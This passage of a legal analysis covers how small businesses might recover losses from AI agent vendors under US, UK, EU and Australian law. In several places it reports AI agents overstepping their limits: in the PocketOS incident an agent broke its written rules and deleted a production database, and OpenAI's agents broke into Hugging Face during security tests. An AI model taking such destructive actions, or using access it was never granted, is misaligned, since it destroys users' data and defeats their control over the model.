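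The words "violation of law" may be more useful, because they cover negligent violations as well as wilful ones. In a 2003 case that Liu discusses, a health plan's contract with a California state agency ruled out money damages, but a court refused to apply that clause to the agency's breach of a statute. A business harmed by an AI agent could make the same argument if it can identify a statute that the vendor broke, such as one on data security or false advertising. An oil company that tried this argument over a well blowout lost in 2006, partly because it could not identify a law that the driller had violated.

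Gross negligence is the more realistic accusation. It means an extreme departure from ordinary care, such as continuing to sell a safety feature that the vendor knows does not work. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled child drowned at a city summer camp, the California Supreme Court held that agreements releasing someone from liability for gross negligence are generally unenforceable. That case involved a full release and a death, so it is less certain that the rule also voids a cap on liability for a company's financial losses. However, Liu's reasoning that the same rule should govern limits and releases helps the customer.

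Courts elsewhere have gone further. Several of the rulings Liu lists concern alarm companies, which resemble vendors of AI agents in that they charge a modest fee and one failure can lead to the loss of a customer's building. Nebraska's highest court, in a case against Wells Fargo Alarm Services, agreed with New York courts that gross negligence defeats clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum, as well as clauses that exclude damages completely. A $240 cap on a $60,000 loss seems nominal enough for that rule to apply.

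This is hard to prove. Even Cursor's reported admission of a "critical bug" in its planning mode would help a customer harmed by the bug only if Cursor had done little about it. Most of the evidence would be in the vendor's internal messages and test results, and arbitration usually gives a customer less access to those than a court would. Texas law is less generous to customers. Its courts have disagreed about whether a contract can waive liability for gross negligence, and in *Bombardier Aerospace v. SPEP Aircraft Holdings* (2019) the Texas Supreme Court enforced a waiver of punitive damages even though the buyers had proved fraud.

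### Unconscionable terms and failed remedies

If the vendor has only broken its contract, the customer can still argue that the cap is unconscionable. In most states, the customer must show both that the contract was made unfairly, for example because it could not be negotiated, and that the cap itself is unreasonably harsh. California courts use a sliding scale, so very strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. A click-through contract is some evidence of unfairness in how the contract was made, but harshness is hard to show when the loss is commercial. Under California's commercial code, an exclusion of consequential damages for commercial losses is valid unless the buyer proves otherwise.

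Some businesses have persuaded courts not to enforce a vendor's terms. In *A&M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a farming company agreed to pay about $32,000 for a machine to sort tomatoes by weight. The machine could not keep up with the harvest, and the company lost much of its crop. The seller's printed form disclaimed all warranties and excluded consequential damages, but the California Court of Appeal enforced neither term. One reason was that the company could not tell beforehand whether the machine would do the job, while the seller was in a good position to know. A shop that rents an AI agent has the same disadvantage in judging whether the agent will work.

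The vendor would answer that the tomato machine never worked properly, whereas its agent completed thousands of tasks before making one terrible mistake. It would add that $40 a month is a fair price only if its liability is capped. Courts have often accepted such arguments. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), another California appeal court enforced YouTube's liability clause against a user whose videos YouTube had removed and later restored without their view counts and comments. Liu also cites a dispute between two businesses over a study of food disinfection equipment, in which the court upheld an exclusion of lost profits. A small customer has a better argument against Intuit's and Cursor's caps, which protect only the vendor, than against a cap that limits both sides' liability.

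Under a separate rule of US sales law, a buyer can claim ordinary damages when a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose". The usual example is a seller who promises only to repair a product and then cannot. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal appeals court applying California law used the rule against a supplier that never fixed the bugs in its medical laboratory software. The contract limited the supplier's liability to the price, but the court let the customer recover more because the failure was so complete.

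This rule will seldom help a business harmed by an agent. Vendors' terms normally offer the customer a small sum of money, which the vendor can always pay, rather than a promise to repair what the agent damages. Under Anthropic's terms, the limits also apply even if the customer's remedies fail in this way, and it is uncertain whether sales law covers a service rented online.

### The UK, Germany, Australia and the EU

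English law gives a small business a better chance of overriding the vendor's terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a vendor that uses its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breach only as far as is reasonable, and it must prove that the limit is reasonable. The court considers what the parties knew when they made the contract, their bargaining power and whether the customer could have bought elsewhere without such a term. If the clause sets a maximum sum, the court also considers the vendor's resources and whether it could have insured against the liability.

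In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the city's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The courts found the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million, but the Court of Appeal enforced a cap equal to the contract price. It did so because the two companies had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the terms. A shop with a $40 subscription is much more like the council than the retailer, though the vendor can still argue that the shop could have kept a backup.

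The reasonableness test applies only if English law would govern the contract even without a clause choosing it, so a California company cannot bring the test into a contract merely by choosing English law. The test also generally does not apply to a contract under foreign law, unless the vendor chose that law mainly to avoid the Act. Anthropic's British customers contract with its Irish subsidiary, which gives it a reason other than avoiding the Act to choose Irish law. Irish law has no equally broad test for liability limits in contracts between businesses. The Act is therefore most useful against British vendors.

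German law is stricter still. Courts there review standard terms between businesses and strike out those that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. A vendor cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. If it carelessly breaks an essential duty under the contract, it can limit its liability, but to no less than the loss that is typical and foreseeable for such a contract. For a bookkeeping agent, that could be far more than a year's fees. If a clause goes too far, the court removes all of it rather than narrowing it, which leaves the vendor with unlimited liability under the general law. Once the customer has shown a breach, the vendor also has to prove that it was not at fault.

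These rules have made German law unpopular with suppliers, some of which choose Swiss law instead. A German shop that contracts with an Irish company under Irish law normally loses the protection too.

Australia's unfair-terms law is harder to avoid. It covers a standard form contract if one party has fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover. A term is void if it creates a significant imbalance, would cause harm and is not reasonably necessary to protect the vendor's legitimate interests. The vendor has to prove that the term is necessary. In 2017 the Australian consumer regulator used an earlier version of the law against the waste company JJ Richards, whose contracts with small businesses gave it an unlimited indemnity. The court declared that term and seven others void. A court could well do the same to Cursor's uncapped customer indemnity.

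Since November 2023, Australian courts have also been able to fine companies for using unfair terms. When the penalties took effect, the maximum was the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or 30% of turnover during the breach. Choosing foreign law does not necessarily protect a vendor that does business in Australia. In *Karpik v Carnival plc* (2023), a case about passengers who caught COVID-19 on a cruise ship, the High Court struck out a ban on class actions in a contract governed by US law. The claimant was a consumer, but the same unfair-terms provision covers small businesses.

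The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives small firms in Europe similar protection, but only against terms about access to data, the use of data, and liability for breaking data-related obligations. Under Article 13, such a term does not bind a business if another business unilaterally imposed it and it is unfair. A term that excludes liability for gross negligence or intentional acts is always unfair. The article might apply if a vendor lost records it had promised to store for a shop, but it would not apply if the vendor's agent paid the wrong supplier.

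The word "imposes" narrows Article 13 further. A term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and could not change it. According to the Act's introductory text, a term that one side simply offers and the other accepts does not qualify. A shop that clicked "I agree" therefore has no protection under Article 13 unless it first asked for better terms, perhaps in an email that went unanswered.

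### False claims about guardrails

A customer can sometimes avoid the cap by showing that the vendor misled it into buying or relying on the agent. "As is" wording removes promises about quality, but it does not excuse a false statement. In a 1966 case that Liu describes, a company sold tomato seed as an early-ripening variety, knowing that it also contained late-ripening plants. The growers lost half a field. The company had limited its liability to the price of the seed, but the court held that this limit did not cover a knowing misdescription, and that section 1668 would have voided the limit if it had.

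Whether marketing of an agent's guardrails supports such a claim depends on several details:

- The statement has to be a fact that someone can check. "Enterprise-grade safety" is sales talk. A statement that a guardrail blocks commands that delete production data is specific enough to be false.
- The vendor must have known that the statement was false or, for a claim of negligent misrepresentation, had no reasonable grounds for believing it.
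- The customer must have relied on it. An owner who first read the documentation after the accident has a poor case.
- The false statement must have led to the loss. If the business had switched the guardrail off, its failure to work would have made no difference.

PocketOS might have satisfied some of these conditions. Cursor's description of its guardrails was specific, but the word "can" allowed for cases where they do not stop a destructive command. No public evidence shows what Cursor knew about their reliability. A California court might also treat a fraud claim by PocketOS as a claim about a broken promise. This happened in the food disinfection case. The limit on damages could not have blocked a fraud claim there, but the claim failed because the customer had not shown a wrong independent of the contract.

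In Texas, a standard clause saying that a landlord made no promises outside the lease does not by itself prevent tenants from suing for fraud. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), the owners of a restaurant said that their landlord's manager had hidden a persistent sewage smell before they signed a lease with such a clause. The Texas Supreme Court held that they could still sue for fraud because they had not clearly agreed that they were not relying on what they had been told.

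Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act also protects businesses with assets under $25 million. A customer that relied on a false description can recover its economic loss and its lawyer's fees, and up to three times the loss if the vendor acted knowingly. A waiver of these rights generally works only if the customer signed it on the advice of its own lawyer, and a customer is unlikely to hire one for a $40 subscription. If Texas law governs the claim, a small Cursor customer with clear evidence of a false statement may be in a better position than one with a negligence claim in California. However, the Texas Supreme Court has allowed companies to limit claims under the Act that are essentially for breach of warranty, so the customer would need to show deception.

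### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without waiting for a customer to sue. Private businesses cannot sue under its main statute. The agency has long held that the statute protects small and medium-sized businesses as well as individuals. That view has not been litigated extensively, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers*.

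DoNotPay promoted its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer nor employed lawyers to check the chatbot's work. An order approved in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. By the same reasoning, a vendor should not advertise that its guardrails stop destructive commands unless it has tested them.

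In a later case that directly involved small businesses, the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The alleged deception included claims that the tool could operate autonomously (DLA Piper, 2025). CFO Dive, citing the complaint, put customers' total losses at roughly $19 million. The FTC announced that the company had settled and accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. But much of the case was about false promises of earnings and refunds, so it is a weaker guide to how the agency would treat an honest vendor whose agent made an expensive mistake.

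The agency has also limited this approach. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, because users could post fake ones. It cancelled that order in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the tool had legitimate uses and that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using it to deceive people. The agency added that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do. A vendor is therefore unlikely to face an FTC case merely because its agent could cause harm, but it could still face one for false claims about the agent's safety.

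Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had opposed the Rytr order from the start. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, he argued that the US should look to existing laws before writing new ones. He also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in security tests that end in a hack, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Days later, a senior official said the agency would demand information from Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR.

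In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson, who objects to treating agents like people. Ferguson argues that when "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. This rules out blaming the software, but it does not settle who should pay when a small business gives the instruction and the vendor's agent goes beyond it. The AI companies in Ferguson's example had both built the agents and set them to work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent at PocketOS broke its written rules but used only access it had been able to find.

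Ferguson emphasized audit trails in a remark at a conference, which binds neither courts nor the agency. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this emphasis creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need detailed logs of who authorized each task, but that goes too far. Such logs would still be valuable evidence in any dispute, and a small business may have to ask the vendor for them.

### What it costs to bring a claim

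Most of these exceptions are worth little unless the business can afford to argue them. Suppose the shop that lost $60,000 on a $40 subscription has a contract with the same dispute clause as Anthropic's commercial terms. The shop must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle, then start an arbitration in San Francisco through JAMS, a private arbitration company. JAMS has recently charged about $2,000 to open a two-party case and added 13% to the arbitrator's fees. The hours and hourly rates below are assumptions, and they are fairly low for a case about disputed law and technical evidence.

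| Cost to the shop | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Shop pays it all | $2,000 |
| Arbitrator | Half of 30 hours at $700, plus 13% | $11,865 |
| Shop's lawyer | 80 hours at $400 | $32,000 |
| Total | | $45,865 |

If the shop defeats both the cap and the exclusions, it wins $60,000 but keeps $14,135 after costs, because in the US even the winner usually pays its own lawyer. If the arbitrator removes the cap but enforces the exclusion of indirect losses, the shop receives at most $15,500 and is more than $30,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. To break even on average, it would need about a 76% chance of winning the full $60,000, and few of the arguments above are that strong. With a one-in-four chance, the loss would have to exceed $183,000 to justify the same costs.

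A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings does not solve the problem. If the shop wins the full $60,000, a one-third share is $20,000, or $250 an hour for 80 hours of work. At even odds of winning, the lawyer would average $125 an hour. The shop also cannot count on an appeal, because courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision over a legal mistake.

Small claims courts are much cheaper where the contract allows them. California's charge less than $100 to file most claims and generally don't allow lawyers to represent either side, so a shop owner faces one of the vendor's employees. They hear claims of up to $6,250 from companies and $12,500 from individuals, including sole traders. The limit is $20,000 in Texas and usually £10,000 in England. An owner with a $5,000 loss can therefore afford to argue that a liability cap is unconscionable, though without a lawyer. Owners are worst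 off when their losses fall between these limits and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because a loss that size could close a small business but is too small to cover the cost of a difficult case.

The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits to make AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But a vendor has little reason to fear lawsuits from customers who each lose $60,000 and have agreed not to sue together.

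## Product liability and negligence claims against the vendor

A business that cannot recover under its contract can still sue the vendor or the model developer in tort, either for negligence or for selling a defective product. The vendor's terms may limit some of these claims too. The larger obstacle is usually the rule against compensating pure economic loss, because businesses harmed by AI agents mostly lose money and data.

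### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

To win a negligence claim, the business has to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injury it causes, even if the company was careful. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), where a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning fits most companies that train or deploy AI.

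US law recognizes three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What the claimant has to show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item differs from its intended design | A corrupted update reaches some customers' agents |
| Design | The design itself is unreasonably dangerous | The agent can delete live data without an approval prompt |
| Warning | The seller did not explain a foreseeable risk properly | The settings page does not mention that automatic execution includes deletions |

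An agent's mistakes will seldom be manufacturing defects, because every customer uses the same model, which makes occasional errors even when it works as designed. A design defect claim fits better, but in most states the business has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

If PocketOS had made such a claim against Railway, it might not have been able to rely on the 48-hour delay that Railway added to its API after the deletion, because US courts usually do not accept a later repair as proof of an earlier defect. But Railway's dashboard already had the same delay, which would have been good evidence that a safer design was available and cheap.

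### Whether a rented agent is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that US judges often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can count if people buy and use them in a similar enough way, but services do not. A vendor can argue that an agent it rents out online is both intangible and a service.

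Courts have been wary of broadening the definition of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California refused to treat the information in a guide to wild mushrooms as a product after two people relied on it and became severely ill. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might count as one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's law because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially.

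Some recent rulings instead look at the particular function that allegedly caused the harm. A federal judge in California did this in 2023 with claims that social media apps had harmed young users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her teenage son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, allowed her to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its messages. The case settled before trial.

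This approach helps a customer whose agent took a harmful action, such as a deletion, because the lack of an approval prompt is a matter of design. A wrong answer about refunds is more like bad advice in a book. But both of those recent cases were about harm to people, and neither involved software that a business had rented. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, so the outcome still depends on the state and the judge.

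### The economic loss rule

Even if an agent is a product, the business usually cannot recover purely financial losses under tort law. The leading case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered four oil supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines after the turbines broke down, seeking repair costs and the income lost while the ships were out of service. Nobody was hurt, and the turbines had damaged only themselves.

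The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty, in negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself. When a product breaks, the buyer has not received what it paid for, and that is a matter for the contract. The buyer can negotiate a warranty or pay a lower price without one. The Court also worried that manufacturers might otherwise owe unlimited sums to everyone whose business depended on a product.

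*East River* was a maritime case and does not bind state courts, but most states have a similar rule. Its reasoning fits companies that charter supertankers better than a shop with a $40 subscription that could not negotiate a warranty, but courts apply the rule to small businesses too.

The economic loss rule can also block claims by a business that has no contract with the software's maker. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well after its consultant used mapping software with a bug. The company sued the software maker for negligence, but a Texas appeals court held that the rule barred the claim. A small business that sues a model developer is in much the same position.

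California allows some negligence claims for lost income if the parties have a "special relationship". In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow renovation work had disrupted its business, because the work was meant to affect that particular restaurant. A model developer can argue that it trained its model for millions of users and did not intend to affect any particular business.

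In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. A customer whose AI agent used a login it hadn't been given might also try to claim trespass, but the vendor would reply that the customer had let the agent into its systems. Delta estimated its losses at over $500 million, enough to justify the cost of a long lawsuit.

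### Is deleted data "other property"?

The economic loss rule does not apply when a defective product damages other property. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a faulty hydraulic system. The boat's first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts. The Supreme Court treated this equipment as other property, so the boat's later owner could recover the equipment's value in tort.

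A business can compare its records to the net, because they were not part of the agent it rented and the agent destroyed them. *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) also gives some support for treating data as property. In that case, New York's highest court held that a company could be liable for wrongfully keeping a person's electronic records, just as it could for keeping paper ones.

But that case was about a different tort, and courts applying the economic loss rule have usually had physical things in mind. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a pharmacy lost data when its computer system failed. A federal appeals court applying Missouri law treated this as a commercial loss that tort law did not cover. The reasoning is that someone buying a system to store records can foresee that it might lose them and can deal with that risk in the contract.

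The database deleted in the PocketOS incident was not in the agent's care, and deleting it had nothing to do with the agent's task. The deletion is therefore easier to describe as damage to separate property than as a product's failure to do its job. No court has settled how to classify such a loss when an AI agent causes it.

If the shop in the earlier example, which lost $60,000, won this argument, it would have a good claim for the $15,500 it spent on a technician and on staff time to rebuild its records. It could also argue that the $41,000 in lost profits followed from the damage to its property. The argument would not help a business whose agent paid the wrong supplier or sold chairs at $25, because that business lost only money.

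### New legislation on AI liability

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help with both problems. It would define AI systems as products and allow claims against their developers in federal court, and its definition of harm includes financial injury. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A business that substantially modified a system could be liable in the same way as the developer. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

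California's AB 316, which is already in force, stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not create a new claim or remove the economic loss rule. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. In a California lawsuit, Cursor could not have blamed the agent, but it could have argued that PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach. The law applies in the same way to a small business when a customer sues it over an agent's mistake.

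### How jurors divide the blame

If a tort claim reaches a US jury, the jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. The business's share reduces what it recovers, and in many states a large enough share eliminates the award. The table shows what a business with a $60,000 loss could recover if the economic loss rule did not block its claim.

| Business's share of the fault | California: reduced in proportion | Texas: nothing above 50% | Georgia: nothing at 50% or more | Maryland: nothing if at fault at all |
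|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 | $0 |
| 41% | $35,400 | $35,400 | $35,400 | $0 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $24,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 people online in the United States, and each judged two of four short cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

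The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system's user, the company that supplied the system and the system itself. The study calls the supplier the deployer, which corresponds to the vendor in the PocketOS case. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

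Of the 190 participants whose answers to both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36%) had partly blamed the AI system in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of these judgments (73%), the supplier did not receive all of the AI's share of the blame in the second round. Some of it went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17.

The 73% figure overstates the effect, because a participant who removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion automatically gives the victim and the user some of the AI's blame. The researchers therefore also counted the judgments that gave the victim or the user more than proportional scaling would, and found 26 out of 95 (27%).

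Leaving out the AI can raise or lower the supplier's share. In a case about a leaked manuscript, two participants first gave the victim 10%, the supplier 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, one participant moved the AI's 15% to the supplier, for a total of 55%. The other cut the supplier's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

In the study, the victim and the user were different people, but a small business that loses its own data through its agent is both. If a Texas jury added the two shares together, the business would be 45% responsible under the first participant's split and would recover $33,000 of a $60,000 loss. Under the second participant's split, it would be 70% responsible and recover nothing.

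This is an extrapolation, and the study has other limits. Participants worked alone and read a short description, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some participants may just have changed their minds. The result for the data deletion case is still discouraging for businesses without backups, because participants gave the victim 41% of the fault on average once the AI was excluded.

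In a third round, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect the money. Some participants learned of a rule with a cutoff, like those in Texas and Maryland, while others learned only of proportional rules. Participants who learned of a cutoff rarely moved a share across it, doing so in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard of one. The average effect was small, at 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour.

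Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them, and that defendant would have to recover the others' shares. This would help a small business harmed by someone else's agent. But if a small business's own agent harmed a customer and the jury found the business 10% at fault, the business might have to pay the whole award and then pursue the vendor, whose terms may cap what it owes. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal could be costly for smaller AI companies.

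### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, and therefore an AI agent, as a product. Its introductory text specifies that this includes software supplied as an online service. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date one day later, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it.

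Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But a product that is substantially modified counts as new, even if the change is a software update from the manufacturer. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if a later update changes its purpose or increases the risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

An injured person can sue the vendor and, if the model is a defective component, the model developer too. Both can be jointly and severally liable, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. A product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. According to the introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

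Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They cannot do so if the cause was software or an update under their control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. This matters for agents because the vendor can change them at any time. A vendor can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that is hard to show for a type of error AI agents are known to make.

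The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can challenge all of these presumptions.

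### Why a company usually cannot use it

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. A limited company cannot, even if it has one owner and no staff. A sole trader can, but not for most business losses:

| What a sole trader loses | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos never used for work | Yes | Private data |
| A contact list used for both work and family | No | Any professional use excludes data |
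| Food in a freezer shared by the family and the business, after the agent switches it off | Yes | Property is excluded only if its use is exclusively professional |
| Stock in a freezer used only by the business | No | Exclusively professional property |
| Money sent to the wrong supplier | No | Pure economic loss |

EU lawmakers made the rule stricter for data than for physical property to avoid too many lawsuits. Even private data is covered only if losing it causes a material loss, so the rule doesn't cover photos that a person can restore from a backup for free.

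If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe with these rules in force, probably nobody could have claimed compensation under them. PocketOS and the car rental firms are companies, and the database held professional data. A traveller who found no car waiting is a natural person, but the cost of a taxi is pure economic loss, which the rules don't cover.

The directive does not prevent claims under national contract or tort law, which can be more generous. French law, for example, has no general bar on negligence claims for financial loss. In Germany, an appeal court ruled in 1995 that deleting data from a customer's disk counted as damage to the disk. That reasoning is less helpful to a business that stores its data with a cloud host, because the host owns the disk.

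### When the small business is the defendant

A small business is more likely to encounter the directive as a defendant than as a claimant. Anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French trade site, says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but that this liability does not cover lost money.

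Suppose a two-person web agency in Lyon rents an agent from an American vendor, adds its own logo and sells it to families as a filing assistant. If a defect makes the agent delete a family's only copies of its photos and the family pays a specialist to recover them, the family can claim the cost from the agency, even though the agency wrote none of the software. The agency can then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor may still be able to rely on the liability cap in their contract, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person.

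The agency could also be liable even if it didn't put its logo on the product. A business that brings a product into the EU market from abroad is liable as an importer, and one that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. An ordinary distributor is liable only if no manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A shop that only uses a rented agent in its office doesn't fall into any of these categories.

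As a special protection for small software makers, a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to try to recover compensation from that firm. A small firm here generally has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting any companies it is linked to. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly, and the larger company has little reason to agree unless it badly wants the software.

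### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Many were behind schedule in late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. It expected more countries to act in the autumn, and some probably have. Northern Ireland must adopt the rules by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK does not have to.

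A directive does not usually give one private party rights against another until a country writes them into national law. If a country misses the deadline for doing so, the injured person may have to rely on its older rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have done more for companies by making it easier for them to obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence claims over AI. It would not have created a right to compensation for pure economic loss where national law had none. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

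The idea has since returned to political debate. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European lawmakers were divided later that month over whether to bring liability rules back.

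### English law

Great Britain still has the older kind of product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examined the Act in a legal statement on harm caused by AI, published on 7 July 2026 according to the law firm Freshfields. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement and consulted other experts. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

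The taskforce thinks the 1987 Act probably does not cover software sold on its own. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts a smart fridge, which the Act may cover, with a standalone AI system, which it probably does not. The law firm HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* points out that even for physical products, only consumers can in practice claim for damaged property. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review how the Act treats software.

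A business therefore has to rely mainly on contract and negligence. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group, says that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A vendor of bookkeeping agents is thus a more promising defendant than the company that trained the model.

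To recover financial loss, the business also has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards it. HSF Kramer described this requirement when the taskforce published its draft in January. Clyde & Co gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in Christmas sales because an AI system underestimated demand. If the retailer had no contract or other dealings with the model developer, it would struggle to show that the developer had assumed responsibility for its sales.

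English law is also unclear on whether deleting a database counts as damaging property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a person could not physically possess a database, although that case was about withholding data from a customer who had not paid.

A vendor's updates could help a customer's negligence claim, because the taskforce considers a developer more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has released updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage safety updates, but says the risk of being sued for not updating will probably outweigh that disincentive. However, the vendor's terms may state that it accepts no such responsibility.

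### Causation and the business's own fault

An English claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Several failures can meet this test at once, as in the PocketOS case. The final statement also discusses cases in which no single failure was enough to cause the damage, such as two waste plants that together pollute a river beyond a safe level. A court may then hold responsible each party that materially contributed to the damage.

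It can be hard to establish why an AI agent acted as it did. A&O Shearman reports that courts may draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep relevant records, and that experts could rerun a system with different inputs or guardrails. Small businesses also have reason to keep logs, because a customer could use a lack of records against them.

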